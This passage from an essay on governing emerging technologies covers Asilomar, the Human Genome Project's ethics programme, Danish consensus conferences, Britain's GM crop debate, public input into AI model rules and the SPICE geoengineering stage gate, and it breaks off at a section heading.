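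Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) compares the results of the two meetings. In 1975 the scientists promised to restrain themselves, and NIH could turn their promise into rules. The 2025 entreaties mostly ask other people to act, so a regulator has no commitment to turn into rules. This difference only partly supports the defence of a narrow agenda, because the 2025 participants also had no moratorium to end and no agency waiting for their advice.

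Several participants doubted that anyone could repeat the original model. The microbiologist Michael Imperiale told Michigan Public that the tools are now too cheap and widespread for a small group to control, and that researchers should not be the only people who decide (*50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain*, 2025).

Their proposals on AI concerned its use in biology. One was to restrict access to data and models according to risk, modeled on the 1975 containment levels. Rice University cites Evo 2, an AI model that can write DNA sequences, as a warning. Its developers left viruses that infect humans out of its training data, but within a month of its publication a user had added them back and posted the new version online. Bromberg acknowledges in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Biotechnology* that many of the proposed safeguards do not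 exist yet or lack adequate testing.

Cobb drew the broader lesson that people should debate a technology before it is commercialized, and thought it was already too late to do much to restrict AI. Since then, some AI company leaders have called for a slowdown. *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety* (Fountain, 2026) describes their difficulty as a collective action problem, in which nobody wants to slow down unless everyone does. Few companies train frontier models, just as few laboratories could join DNA in 1974. But the AI companies already sell their products and depend mainly on private money, so no public funder could make their promises conditions of a grant, as NIH did with the scientists' promises.

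## The ethics programme of the Human Genome Project

The Asilomar organisers kept most ethical questions off the agenda. James Watson, who had wanted to end the 1974 pause with or without rules, later funded the study of such questions as head of the Human Genome Project at NIH. The project mapped and sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003. In October 1988, a reporter's question at a press conference prompted Watson to set aside part of its budget to study its effects on society. "We should devote real money to discussing these issues", he said, as quoted in *Self critical federal science*. The resulting programme on ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) began making grants in 1990 and still does. The Human Genome Project was the first federal science programme to fund the study of its own effects, as AI companies now do with their societal impact teams.

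### A fixed share of the budget

The programme received 3% of the NIH project's budget at first and about 5% from 1991. The Department of Energy, the project's other main funder, set nothing aside until Senator Al Gore challenged one of its officials at a hearing in 1989. The department then committed 3%, according to Dolan, Lee and Cho's *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (2022). In 1993 Congress required NIH by law to spend at least 5%, so later directors could not cut the share. Annual spending grew from $1.57 million in 1990 to $23.53 million in 2023, according to *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024), published by the National Human Genome Research Institute, the part of NIH that ran the project.

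Most of the money went to academics who proposed their own studies. According to NHGRI's *Review of the Ethical, Legal and Social Implications Research Program*, by 1995 the institute had paid for 126 projects and related activities and was funding between a fifth and a quarter of applications. Some of the programme's work concerned value impacts. A workshop in January 1991 examined how the project might change people's ideas of "disease", "normalcy" and "humanness". One grant funded a study of what doctors assume about health and normality, and another funded a study of genetics in popular culture.

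Because the programme already had money, researchers could also study new tests early. Scientists found the cystic fibrosis gene in 1989, before the programme existed, and the eight studies of how to offer the test started two years later. In those studies, the public was much less interested in testing than expected, and most people who took the test did not become unduly anxious. The institute invited proposals on inherited cancers in 1994, and the studies began before anyone had found a breast cancer gene. Researchers could therefore observe the first families to face a real test, which gives better evidence than asking people to imagine one.

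### Eighteen years to a law on discrimination

The programme's 1990 call for proposals began its list of topics with fairness in insurance and employment. A working group of lawyers, ethicists, geneticists and others was supposed to turn findings into policy, and in 1991 it created a task force on genetic information and insurance.

| Year | Step | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Task force recommendations | Would stop health insurers using genetic information to deny or limit cover |
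| 1995 | Guidance from the federal employment discrimination agency | Applied disability law to employers who discriminate on genetic grounds |
| 1996 | Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) | Stopped group health plans treating a genetic risk as an existing illness |
| 2000 | Order by President Clinton | Covered federal employees |
| 2008 | Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act | Covered health insurance and most employers |

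Congress took 15 years to turn the task force's main recommendation into a general law. Louise Slaughter, a Democrat from New York, introduced a bill in 1995. The Senate passed versions of the law unanimously in 2003 and 2005, but the House never voted on them. Slaughter introduced the successful bill in 2007, and it passed the Senate 95 to 0 and the House 414 to 1. The delay probably did less harm than it might have, because few healthy people took genetic tests in those years.

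Dolan and colleagues, whose affiliations include an NHGRI-funded centre, give the programme too much credit when they list the act among the outcomes that ELSI research "produced". The working group held its 1995 workshop on insurance jointly with a national breast cancer partnership, and NHGRI claimed only that the legislators who wrote several bills had considered the resulting recommendations. Still, the programme identified the problem early and proposed a remedy close to the one Congress adopted.

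The act does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance, or employers with fewer than 15 workers. In most states a life insurer can still ask a healthy applicant about a genetic test and refuse cover because of the result. Insurers argue that people who learn of a high risk could otherwise buy large policies at the ordinary price, which would raise premiums for everyone else. That concern is reasonable, but letting insurers use test results gives healthy people a reason to avoid a test that might help them. The 1990 call had referred to insurance in general, but the task force examined only health insurance, and the law's insurance provisions have the same limit.

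### Tests without a doctor

In 2007 the California company 23andMe began selling DNA tests directly to the public. Customers posted a saliva sample and learned about their ancestry and health risks.

The programme had partly foreseen this. Its 1990 list included commercialisation, and a second task force studied the quality and marketing of genetic tests and published its final report in 1997. But the experts who set its education priorities in 1995 assumed that doctors and nurses would explain tests to patients, so they put training health professionals first. Customers of 23andMe did not need a doctor, and many wanted to know about their ancestors rather than their health.

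*When genomics companies act as biobanks* explains that 23andMe's customers often saw it as a health or ancestry service, while its business centred on licensing their data to drug and biotechnology companies. Watson had told a congressional hearing in 1991 that the idea of "a huge databank of genetic information on millions of people is repulsive", but by 2025 the company had more than 15 million customers.

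### The sale of 23andMe

23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. The drug company Regeneron won the first auction with a bid of $256 million (Ruwitch, 2025, *Judge OKs sale of 23andMe*). More than two dozen states sued, arguing that a bankrupt firm should not be able to sell genetic data like any other asset. After a second round of bidding, a nonprofit run by 23andMe co-founder Anne Wojcicki bought the company's assets for $305 million. By mid-June, about 1.9 million customers had asked for their data to be deleted (Fortune, 2025). The judge called the sale of genetic data "a scary proposition" but noted that lawmakers had not banned it.

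Thirty years earlier, researchers funded by the programme had proposed a rule for this situation. Annas, Glantz and Roche (1995) drafted a complete federal bill in *The Genetic Privacy Act and Commentary*, with a grant from the Energy Department's share of the programme. They compared a person's DNA to a "future diary" that a stranger could read before its owner knew it existed. Section 162 would have required anyone planning to transfer control of genetic records to first notify the people concerned and name the new holder. Each person could then agree to the transfer or have the records returned.

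This precise warning came 12 years before 23andMe sold its first test. The remedy was weaker than it sounds, because the transfer could go ahead if someone did not reply to the notice by the deadline. One customer told Ruwitch that his family had "mostly forgot" about the test after getting the results, and many people like him would probably have missed the notice.

The bill's penalties were much tougher. Anyone who negligently disclosed genetic information would owe each victim at least $25,000. In 2023 hackers stole personal data, including genetic information, on about 6.9 million 23andMe customers. If the bill had applied and a court had treated the breach as a negligent disclosure for every victim, the company would have owed at least $172.5 billion. Claims Journal's *Judge Approves $46.75 Million Payout for 23andMe Data Breach Victims* (2026) reports the actual settlement, which comes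 to less than $7 per person affected. The proposed penalty was too blunt, since no company could have paid $172.5 billion. But even a hundredth of that amount would have given a firm a strong reason to keep less data.

Oregon adopted many of the bill's provisions in 1995, according to *Dangerous Intersections* in Issues in Science and Technology. In 1996 Senator Pete Domenici introduced a federal bill based largely on the earlier one, but Congress did not pass it. The question came up again in 2009, when the genetics company deCODE went bankrupt, as *Competition in human genetic technologies* notes. In 2025 the federal health privacy rules under HIPAA did not necessarily apply to 23andMe, because it sold a consumer test. State attorneys general negotiated the extra protections its customers received during the sale, including a way for regulators to check that the new owner honours deletion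 requests.

### Police searches of family trees

In April 2018 California police arrested a former police officer for a series of murders and rapes committed in the 1970s and 1980s. Investigators had uploaded a DNA profile from a crime scene to GEDmatch, a free website where people compare profiles to find relatives. The results included distant cousins of the killer, and investigators built family trees from these matches until they identified a suspect.

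The method works even if the suspect has never taken a DNA test. Suppose he has 800 relatives who are third cousins or closer, and one person in 200 has uploaded a profile (both figures are invented). If relatives decide independently, the chance that at least one is in the database is 1 − 0.995⁸⁰⁰, or about 98%. Each user's choice to share a profile therefore affects hundreds of people who did not make that choice, and this changes what relatives can reasonably expect of one another.

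A panel that the programme helped to fund came close to predicting such searches. The National Research Council's *DNA Technology in Forensic Science* (1992) advised against a police databank of the whole population, partly because DNA, unlike a fingerprint, can reveal who is related to whom. It also observed that private laboratories were already storing DNA, in some cases for anyone who paid. The panel had noted both parts of the later problem 26 years before the arrest, but its advice concerned government databanks. In 1992 there were no websites where members of the public published their own DNA profiles. Annas and colleagues warned that one person's DNA reveals information about parents, siblings and children, yet their bill let police collect and analyse DNA for identification wherever state law allowed it.

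Restrictions on police searches of genealogy databases came only after the searches had begun. In 2019 GEDmatch limited police to the profiles of users who had opted in, and in 2021 Maryland and Montana passed laws restricting the searches.

### The working group and its funder

The programme's policy arm lasted less than ten years. Early in 1996 Francis Collins, who had replaced Watson, vetoed a planned anthology on behavioural genetics. Lori Andrews, the law professor who chaired the working group, resigned in February and accused the institute of interfering with the group's budget and public positions. Collins denied stopping the group from expressing opinions, but said there had to be "some limits to its autonomy". The sociologist Troy Duster, who took over temporarily, called it absurd to spend 95% on sequencing and 5% on the social consequences, and suggested an equal split.

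In April, Collins and his counterpart at the Energy Department appointed a committee to evaluate the programme, so one party to the dispute helped choose its members. The committee studied the agencies' documents, interviewed past and present officials and members of the working group, invited written comments and held a public forum. This method could show how people thought the programme was working, but not whether its studies had changed anyone's decisions.

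NHGRI's *Report on the Joint NIH/DOE Committee* recorded "serious concerns" about the working group's lack of resources and independence, and about staff who did not share essential information with it. The committee thought the group's task was too broad for any single body. It recommended keeping the ethics grants alongside the scientific programme and moving policy work to a new committee under the Secretary of Health and Human Services. The working group's remaining members resigned, and its policy work had ended by 1997. The secretary's committee on genetic testing began in 1998, and its successor lasted until 2011.

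Later reviews looked mainly at the research itself and how it reached policymakers. A review in 2000 found very few legal, philosophical, sociological or economic analyses among the grants. In 2005 the programme's advisers concluded that it was "statutorily not capable" of presenting specific policy recommendations effectively. No one has yet systematically compared the programme's warnings with later events, so the three cases above are only a small sample.

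### Paying for one's own critics

Critics have long suspected that the programme existed to protect the project. Andrews reported that Watson said he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". She had fallen out with the programme by then, but *Grand Challenges in Global Health* also quotes Watson as saying of it, "It kept us from being attacked".

The funders' later behaviour is better evidence of how independent the researchers were than Watson's motives are. The Energy Department paid for a bill that would have restricted geneticists' use of DNA samples, and had itself asked for the initial guidelines. But Collins could veto a project by the advisers inside his institute. University researchers seem to have had more freedom than the people whose job was to advise the funder directly.

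Dependence may have had more effect on which questions people studied. Some bioethicists feared that the grants would draw scholars towards the uses of genetics and away from whether the project was a good idea. Dolan and colleagues suggest that studies with no clinical use may have received lower priority, which might explain a shortage of work on broader social implications. Value impacts were especially likely to be neglected. The 1991 question about "normalcy" led to a few grants, while insurance was the subject of a task force and eventually a law.

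The programme also had no authority over the science, but this matters less than it seems because the harms came from how insurers, companies and police used genetic information. Stopping the sequencing could have prevented some of these harms, but it would also have meant giving up the medical benefits.

The programme's weak links to lawmakers were a more serious fault. In 1992 a House committee proposed an independent advisory commission, paid for partly from ELSI funds. The committee argued, much as Collingridge would have, that rules on genetic information would be "more effective and less expensive to implement if established in advance". Congress did not create the commission.

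Defenders answer that useful knowledge takes time. Before 1990 there was almost no literature on how to assess the social effects of a new technology, according to Dolan and colleagues, and ELSI scholars have since produced thousands of articles and books. In 2020 the programme spent 18% of its budget on training. ELSI research also informed a report that was part of the evidence in the 2013 case in which the Supreme Court ruled that companies cannot patent naturally occurring genes. Wylie Burke and colleagues, who worked in the programme's research centres, argue that it would be a mistake to demand that every such programme directly affect policy. This seems right for individual grants, since researchers do not control whether Congress passes a law.

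The programme as a whole is harder to defend. The 1993 law guaranteed that someone would study the effects of genetics, but did not oblige anyone to respond to the results. Congress passed a law on discrimination because Slaughter and patient groups kept pressing for one. The proposed rule on transferring records had a Senate sponsor for a time, but after that no federal agency had to explain why the rule was not needed. A duty to answer major recommendations in writing within a year would have cost very little compared with the research, and would have forced someone to consider section 162 before 23andMe had any customers.

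The guaranteed funding has continued for more than twenty years after the genome project ended. In May 2026 the institute proposed to renew the main research grants, with only minor changes to the wording of the call for applications (NHGRI's *Renewal of Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) Research (Clinical Trial Optional)* (2026)).

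## Danish consensus conferences and Britain's debate on GM crops

The genome project's ethics programme mostly paid academics to look for effects on society. The Danish parliament created a Board of Technology by a law of June 1985, and the Board began putting such questions to laypeople. The US Office of Technology Assessment never did this. In *Reinventing Technology Assessment*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Richard Sclove claims that lay participation deepens the social and ethical analysis. This is plausible, since specialists can stop noticing which of their assumptions are about values. But Sclove campaigns for the method, so his claim needs checking against cases.

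### How a consensus conference works

*Lay Citizen Deliberations* (Hendriks 2005) traces the consensus conference to a type of meeting that Americans developed in 1977 for experts to assess medical technologies. The Danes gave the main role to laypeople. *Experts on public trial* (Blok 2007) describes the usual steps.

1. The Board recruits 14 to 16 citizens from different backgrounds. It also appoints six to eight specialists to a planning committee, which makes sure that the experts represent a range of disciplines.
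2. A writer, often a science journalist, prepares an introduction to the subject. The committee approves it and the citizens read it.
3. The citizens meet to draft their questions and choose the experts they want to hear from the committee's suggestions. Perko (2025) puts this preparation at two weekends.
4. At the conference, the experts answer the questions in public.
5. The citizens write a joint verdict, without settling disagreements by majority vote.
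6. The Board sends the verdict to members of parliament and others with an interest in the subject.

A panel of 14 people is too small to show how common an opinion is, but its members can raise concerns. If one person in ten has a particular worry, the chance that at least one of 14 randomly chosen people has it is 1 − 0.9¹⁴, or about 77%. If only one person in 50 has the worry, the chance is about 25%.

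Blok attended a May 2003 conference on environmental economics, which includes methods for putting a price on damage to nature. The lay panel's questions forced economists to defend assumptions they normally took for granted. Blok thinks the economists did badly because they had not reflected on their own values. He could not observe the panel's private discussions, so he inferred from its written verdict which experts had persuaded it. Rival experts at the conference also criticised the economists, so the laypeople did not expose these assumptions alone.

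Some conferences dealt with value impacts directly. In its introduction to *Consensus Conference on Gene Therapy*, the Danish Board of Technology asked how people's perception of themselves and of disease would change as doctors made more "adjustments" to the body. The question may not have started with the panel. The conference took place in September 1995, about 17 years before European regulators first approved a gene therapy in 2012.

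### Gene technology in 1987

The first conference, in 1987, was about gene technology in industry and agriculture. According to The Scientist's *Danes Ban Genetic Release*, a Danish law from summer 1986 already prohibited the release of genetically engineered organisms unless the environment minister approved a special case.

Parliament was also deciding how to spend 500 million kroner on biotechnology research over four years. It eventually refused to let the programme pay for genetic manipulation of higher animals. The parliamentary papers cast doubt on the claim, often made by supporters of consensus conferences, that this was the first conference's achievement.

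| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 December 1986 | First debate on the programme. No speaker proposes excluding animals. |
| 10 March 1987 | The environmental group NOAH writes to the committee and raises ethical problems with giving growth hormone to cows. |
| 7 May 1987 | The committee rules out genetic experiments on humans and higher animals, but allows work on animal cells. |
| 21 May 1987 | Parliament approves the programme by 103 votes to 6. |

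The committee's report, *Betænkning over Forslag til folketingsbeslutning* (Folketinget, the Danish parliament, 1987), set out the exclusion. Two weeks later, Elisabeth Bruun Olesen of the small Left Socialist party told parliament that the Board had "just held" its conference. She said the participants had disagreed about gene technology but shared doubts after hearing so many unanswered questions and so much confusion from researchers and industry. She was arguing against the programme, so she had reason to stress the doubts.

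If the conference took place after 7 May, the committee had already decided on the exclusion before the panel wrote its verdict, though the preparatory weekends could still have influenced the decision. But in the record of the final debate, Folketinget's *Anden (sidste) behandling af beslutningsforslag nr. B 44* (1987), nobody who supported the exclusion mentioned the conference. Jytte Hilden, a Social Democrat, talked about countless meetings around the country where audiences had been terrified of "fantasy animals". The exclusion probably came from this wider public debate, in which the conference was one event among many.

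The debate supports the case for asking the public. In December, members talked mainly about exports, farm surpluses and how to organise the research (Folketinget, 1986). By May, they had to answer a moral question about what scientists may do to animals. The warning also came very early, because no company sold meat or fish from a genetically engineered animal until 2017, when a salmon went on sale in Canada.

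The Board gained from the final programme. The education minister, Bertel Haarder, had proposed that it share the work on public information and technology assessment with several other bodies, but the committee put the Board in charge of the money, 3 million kroner for 1987 and 6 million for 1988.

### The end of the Board's public funding

The governing parties had voted against creating the Board, and in March 1988 they opposed extending its life. Haarder complained that he had expected something like the American office, with first-rate experts advising parliament, but that parliament had created another adult education association in a country that already had plenty. He also objected to the Board giving 1.2 million kroner to NOAH, which in his view had no expertise in gene technology. Folketinget's *1. beh. af f. t.l. vedr. et teknologinævn* (1988) records a Conservative member's warning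 against encouraging fear of technology. The Board survived because the Social Democrats, the Socialist People's Party and the Social Liberals together had a majority.

The Board held more than 20 consensus conferences between 1987 and 2011, according to Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation. The government dissolved the Board in 2011, and a private foundation took over its work and much of its name the next year. The US office had lost its funding after Republicans won control of Congress, but the Danish case is harder to explain by partisan hostility, because the three parties that had saved the Board in 1988 were governing Denmark together by the end of 2011.

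### Britain asks everyone

Britain held a Danish-style consensus conference in November 1994, when 16 laypeople questioned experts on plant biotechnology. Times Higher Education reports that the laypeople spent two weekends preparing seven questions and three days debating them before an audience and the press. Food from genetically modified (GM) crops reached British shops in 1996. After a public outcry, supermarkets began removing GM ingredients from their own products in the late 1990s.

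In 2003 the government paid for a much larger exercise, "GM Nation?", to help it decide whether to let farmers grow GM crops commercially. An independent board ran it alongside separate government reviews of the science and the economics. The debate opened in June with six regional meetings. Greenpeace's *The GM public debate* (2003) complains that the government did not advertise these meetings, and says that Greenpeace supporters were among the few who came. Local groups then held between 400 and 700 meetings, according to the Open University. Anyone could fill in a feedback form on paper or online.

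The organisers knew that people with strong opinions were more likely to take part. They therefore recruited ten discussion groups, which they called "narrow but deep", and excluded anyone who already knew much about GM crops or was involved in the controversy. Each group met at the beginning and end of the consultation. After the debate, independent evaluators commissioned the polling company MORI to survey a representative sample.

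| Source of opinions | Who took part | What they thought |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback forms | 36,557 forms from people who chose to respond | 54% never wanted GM crops grown in Britain, and 86% were not happy to eat GM food |
| Narrow-but-deep groups | Ten recruited groups | More open to possible benefits, but increasingly worried about risks as they learned more |
| MORI survey | 1,363 people aged 15 or over | 36% opposed GM food, and 85% thought too little was known about its long-term effects on health |

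The figures for the forms come from GMWatch's *Most Britons oppose GM crops*. FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004) describes the evaluators' much lower estimate of opposition. Counting everyone who was not happy to eat GM food as an opponent implies that opponents were about 11 times as likely as anyone else to return a form. The real difference in response rates was probably smaller, because a person can dislike a food without wanting to stop others from eating it. But the forms clearly overstated how many people were firmly against GM crops.

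People in the recruited groups and the survey were not very enthusiastic either. In the survey, 44% agreed that GM crops could benefit the environment and 56% that they could benefit people in developing countries, according to Ipsos' *GM Food*, but most people still thought that too little was known. The debate's organisers concluded that the general population wanted caution. Times Higher Education's *Better public understanding of GMOs leads to greater scepticism, finds UK study* (2003) also reports their finding that people's attitudes hardened as they became more engaged. This challenges the hope that information will win the public over, but it does not prove that better-informed people are right to object, because some of the hardening may have come from the materials or from hearing other people's worries.

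Participants also raised concerns that a safety review would normally leave out and that more toxicology would not have answered. They wanted GM crops to benefit society and not only producers, and many mistrusted both the government and multinational companies. According to FoodNavigator's *GM Nation?* (2003), people suspected that the government had already made up its mind and that the debate was only "camouflage".

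### How much was left to decide

In March 2004 the government announced that it saw no scientific case for a general ban. It approved one type of GM maize in principle, with conditions on how farmers grew it, and opposed the GM beet and oilseed rape that researchers had tested in large farm trials. Fields of GM beet and rape had supported less wildlife than fields of ordinary crops, while GM maize had supported more. The decision was cautious, as the public had asked, but the government would probably have made much the same decision from the trials alone.

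A ban was hardly possible by then. The European Union had approved this maize for sale in 1998, five years before the debate. Under European law, a government could block an approved crop only if it had new evidence of a risk to health or the environment, so public opposition was not sufficient grounds. In May 2003, just before the debate opened, the United States, Canada and Argentina started a case at the World Trade Organization over Europe's delays in approving GM products. Farmers elsewhere were already growing GM crops on more than 60 million hectares, and seed companies had invested accordingly.

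European law had limited Denmark too. The country relaxed its near-total ban on releases in 1991 in response to a European directive (Toft, 1996, *Denmark*). Genus and Stirling mention the general criticism that public engagement often stays marginal because others have already made the important commitments elsewhere. This criticism fits both cases.

Although the law was largely fixed, British shoppers and farmers still had a good deal of power over the market. No law required supermarkets to sell GM food, and consumer pressure had already led most of them not to, which the official debate could not do. At the end of March 2004, Bayer, the company behind the maize, abandoned its plans to sell it in Britain because it thought the government's conditions made the crop uneconomic. British farmers have not grown GM crops commercially since.

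In 2015, 12 years after Britain's debate, the European Union changed its law to let members restrict the growing of GM crops for reasons other than safety. Some participants in the debate had wanted this choice. Denmark, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland all used the new power.

### Measuring the influence of assessment offices

Europe had 18 technology assessment agencies by about 2010, many of them serving parliaments. Researchers have found it difficult to compare their influence. TAMI, a European project that published its results in 2004, proposed that an assessment can lead people to learn something, change their opinion or do something differently. The project applied each kind of effect to the technology itself, to its place in society and to policy. These categories are useful, but an office can nearly always show that somebody learned something. Under a standard that does not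 count a published report as a result, only a changed action qualifies.

The best direct evidence on Denmark comes from Joss (1998), *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*. Joss surveyed members of parliament by post, interviewed some in depth, and polled Danes on whether they had heard of the conferences. He concluded that participation supports existing decision-making but does not replace it. Politicians' own accounts help show whether they noticed a panel's verdict, but they are weaker evidence of whether it changed a vote, because a member may cite a panel that agrees with a position they already held.

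Most other studies have the further weakness of being written by people closely involved in organising or promoting consensus conferences, and they concentrate on practical matters, as Marris and Joly (1999) point out in *Between Consensus and Citizens*. They counted 18 conferences in Denmark by 1999 and at least 19 elsewhere. The method's spread shows that organisers liked it, but its influence on policy is much harder to establish.

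Lars Klüver, who long worked at the Danish Board, has described how the role of public participation in policy changed as it became common. In the account of his views in *Democratising Agri-Biotechnology* (2009), supporters first promoted participation so that people could challenge the assumptions behind policy and influence decisions. An agency that consults the public routinely, however, may mainly want its existing plans to go more smoothly.

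### AI developers ask the public

AI developers can act on public input more directly than the British government could, because they write the rules for their own models. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans what rules an AI model should follow. Participants proposed rules and voted on one another's. Anthropic turned the most widely supported rules into a "constitution", a list of principles that it used to train a small experimental model.

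About half of the public's ideas overlapped with the constitution Anthropic had written. The public version put more weight on objectivity and on making the model accessible to people with disabilities. In tests, the model trained on it showed less social bias than a comparison model and performed about as well on language and mathematics. Anthropic included a principle from this exercise about respecting disability rights when it released its Claude 3 models in March 2024. Laypeople had therefore raised a value that the developer had neglected and changed a commercial product, although the change was one principle among dozens and came after Claude had been on sale for a year.

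Meta's forum on generative AI later in 2023 was closer to the Danish method. More than 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed chatbots in small online groups and put questions to experts. Most thought that a chatbot could behave like a human as long as users knew that it was AI. This question concerned a value impact, namely what people may expect from something that talks like a person. But participants had only a few hours of discussion, so their answers were first reactions.

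In August 2025 OpenAI published a comparison of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, with the views of more than 1,000 people from different countries. The participants ranked possible answers to difficult requests and explained their choices. They mostly agreed with the Model Spec. Where they disagreed, OpenAI's staff drafted changes, and the company adopted some and put off or rejected others. It explained these decisions publicly, which the US Congress never had to do for the genome programme's recommendations. But OpenAI chose the requests, so participants were unlikely to raise concerns that the requests didn't touch on.

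Anthropic used a more open format in December 2025, when an AI interviewer asked roughly 81,000 Claude users what they hoped for and feared from AI. The company published the results in March 2026. Open questions are better for finding effects that nobody at the company has thought of. But the sample has the same fault as the British feedback forms, because only people who used Claude and wanted to talk about it took part. It missed people who don't use Claude but may still be affected by AI, such as someone who has begun to doubt whether a friend wrote their own condolence letter.

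All four exercises took place after chatbots were in wide use. Participants were asked how a model should behave or what people wanted from it, but they did not get to decide whether to release a model.

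## The SPICE balloon test and reviews with power to stop a project

By the time Britain debated GM crops, European law left it little to decide. Assessment can start earlier, inside the research project, while researchers are still choosing materials and designs. Dutch scholars and officials began developing this approach, called constructive technology assessment, in the 1980s. Fisher, Mahajan and Mitcham explain in *Midstream Modulation of Technology* that it brings more people and more issues into design decisions, for example by adding criteria that a product must meet.

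Fisher and colleagues also present work inside laboratories as a partial answer to Collingridge's dilemma. Researchers in the middle of a project know more about it than the officials who set its priorities, and they can change more than later regulators can. But they can change only what their budget, equipment and managers allow, and Fisher and colleagues concede that researchers who think harder about their work may still do nothing differently.

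### Social scientists in the laboratory

Erik Fisher tried the idea in an engineering laboratory at the University of Colorado. For twelve weeks he discussed research decisions with three graduate engineers. They considered what each decision was, what was relevant to it, what the alternatives were, and what would probably follow. Fisher wanted the engineers to notice that they could change their decisions. Fisher and Mahajan report in *Midstream Modulation of Nanotechnology Research in an Academic Laboratory* that he did not try to change any himself.

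One of the three did change several. *Laboratory Engagements* (Fisher, 2008) describes an attempt to grow carbon nanotubes inside a fibre. The researcher could at first think of only one catalyst, ferrocene, which was messy to use, but then suggested ferrofluid, a magnetic liquid. The ferrocene experiment failed and the ferrofluid worked. The researcher also changed how the laboratory disposed of waste, altered the experimental setup and wrote safety rules.

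These are changes in practice, which most published assessments can't demonstrate. But the changes all concerned health, safety and the environment, where engineers already agree about what counts as harm. The study was also very small, and Fisher was evaluating his own method.

Later studies mostly found changes in how researchers talked. *STIR* (Fisher and Guston, 2012) describes a programme of 20 laboratory studies by ten doctoral students. One laboratory director told a student, "We don't really make decisions around here", but a researcher in the same study later exclaimed that he had just made one. *Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration* (Yaddanapudi, Fisher and Hahn, 2026) reports using the method with four scientists for twelve weeks. One had thought of the social side of the work mainly as keeping the facility secure, but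 by the end was talking about benefits to society. The changes were mainly in awareness and attitude, with a few in behaviour.

A social scientist working in a laboratory has no authority over the project. If the problem is the project's purpose, a graduate student can't fix it by choosing another catalyst, but someone who controls the funding might be able to.

### The balloon and the stage gate

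Large volcanic eruptions cool the Earth by putting sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it forms a layer that reflects sunlight. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 lowered global temperatures by about 0.5°C for roughly two years. Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering (SPICE) was a British project to study whether people could do something similar deliberately. It received £1.6 million after a funding workshop in 2010, mostly from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public body.

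Nearly all of SPICE took place on computers and in laboratories. The exception was a test in which engineers would use a tethered balloon to raise a hose one kilometre and pump up about 150 litres of water, roughly two baths' worth. They wanted to see how the balloon and tether moved in the wind. A working system would have been about 20 times as tall.

EPSRC required this test to pass a stage gate, a review that a project must pass before moving to its next step. Phil Macnaghten, a social scientist, chaired the panel, which also included experts in atmospheric science and aerospace engineering and a member of a civil society group. The panel met in June 2011 and applied five criteria. Matthew Watson, the Bristol volcanologist who led SPICE, described the result on his blog, The Reluctant Geoengineer (2011).

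| Criterion | Panel's finding |
|---|---|
| The team has identified and managed the risks, and they are acceptable | Met |
| The test complies with the relevant regulations | Met |
| The team explains the nature and purpose of the project clearly | More work needed, with two-way communication |
| The team has described possible applications and effects, and has ways to review them | More work needed on the wider context |
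| The team has ways to learn what the public and interested groups think | More work needed to identify and involve more groups |

An ordinary safety review would have applied only the first two criteria and let the balloon fly. The other three reflect ideas from a framework for responsible innovation that Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Macnaghten set out in 2013, using SPICE as their main example. The framework, which Genus and Stirling also summarise, has four parts. Anticipation means exploring possible effects without claiming to predict them. Reflection means examining the purposes and motives behind the work, and inclusion means listening to people outside it. Responsiveness means changing the direction or pace of the work based on what the first three reveal.

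In SPICE, the fourth criterion required anticipation and the fifth required inclusion. The team also had to reflect on what the balloon was ultimately for. The gate provided responsiveness, because EPSRC could withhold permission. The genome project's ethics programme did plenty of anticipatory work, but nobody in it could delay an experiment.

### Objections to a harmless test

The SPICE team announced the test in September 2011, while it was still doing the extra work. The test was due in October, according to Scientific American's *U.K. Geoengineering Tests Delayed until Spring*. The funders postponed it on 29 September. Environmental groups had written to demand a halt, but Watson (2011) said that the panel had recommended the delay and that the decision came before the letter. He had an interest in saying so, but the panel's request for wider engagement three months earlier supports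 his account.

During the delay, researchers interviewed 29 people, including 12 from environmental and humanitarian groups and 11 scientists, and held a workshop for 15. Stilgoe, Watson and Kuo (2013), in *Public Engagement with Biotechnologies Offers Lessons for the Governance of Geoengineering Research*, found wide agreement that the test posed no direct environmental risk, but it was still contentious. One person called it "the imaginary made real", and others objected that it was meant to bring use of the technology closer.

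One common fear was a change in values, that people might feel less obliged to cut their emissions if they believed engineers could cool the planet. Another was that money and careers would become tied to one technique and entrench it.

The interviews can't show how common these views were, because the researchers chose people who were critical but constructive, then asked them to recommend others. Two of the three authors also worked on SPICE. Members of the public who discussed the test in separate workshops were more permissive. *A Sociotechnical Framework for Governing Climate Engineering* describes their view as "reluctant acceptance" and a wish for international rules.

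### The patent

By the time the team cancelled the test in May 2012, a patent application had become part of the argument over it. Cressey's *Canceled*, a report for *Nature*, says the application covered equipment for spreading solid particles in the stratosphere from a balloon or airship. Peter Davidson, a consultant, and Hugh Hunt, a Cambridge engineer on the SPICE team, had submitted it before anyone proposed the project. Davidson had also been a mentor at the 2010 workshop, where mentors helped recommend which projects to fund, though he said he had stayed out of discussions of SPICE.

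Accounts differ on who knew about it. Davidson said EPSRC was "well aware" that he might have some intellectual property. Another mentor, Tim Kruger, knew that Davidson was looking into commercial opportunities but did not know about the patent application. According to an article in The Conversation, the funders heard about the potential conflict of interest before they awarded the grant. Watson said the project team learned the details only a year into the project. Cressey reported no suggestion that anyone had acted improperly.

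If the funders did know, they missed a good opportunity to include ownership in the gate's criteria. The Asilomar organisers had also left out ownership.

In the discussion thread *Geoengineering experiment cancelled amid patent row*, started by Sam Carana in 2012, the engineer Stephen Salter pointed out that a patent does not stop other people from doing research. This patent concerned solid particles, while the test would have used water. Hunt said that any income would go to a trust for climate charities. These are good replies to the claim that the patent blocked the science, but they do less to reassure someone who worries about private control of the climate, because the patent linked a supposedly modest engineering test to a system for large-scale use.

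### What the gate caused

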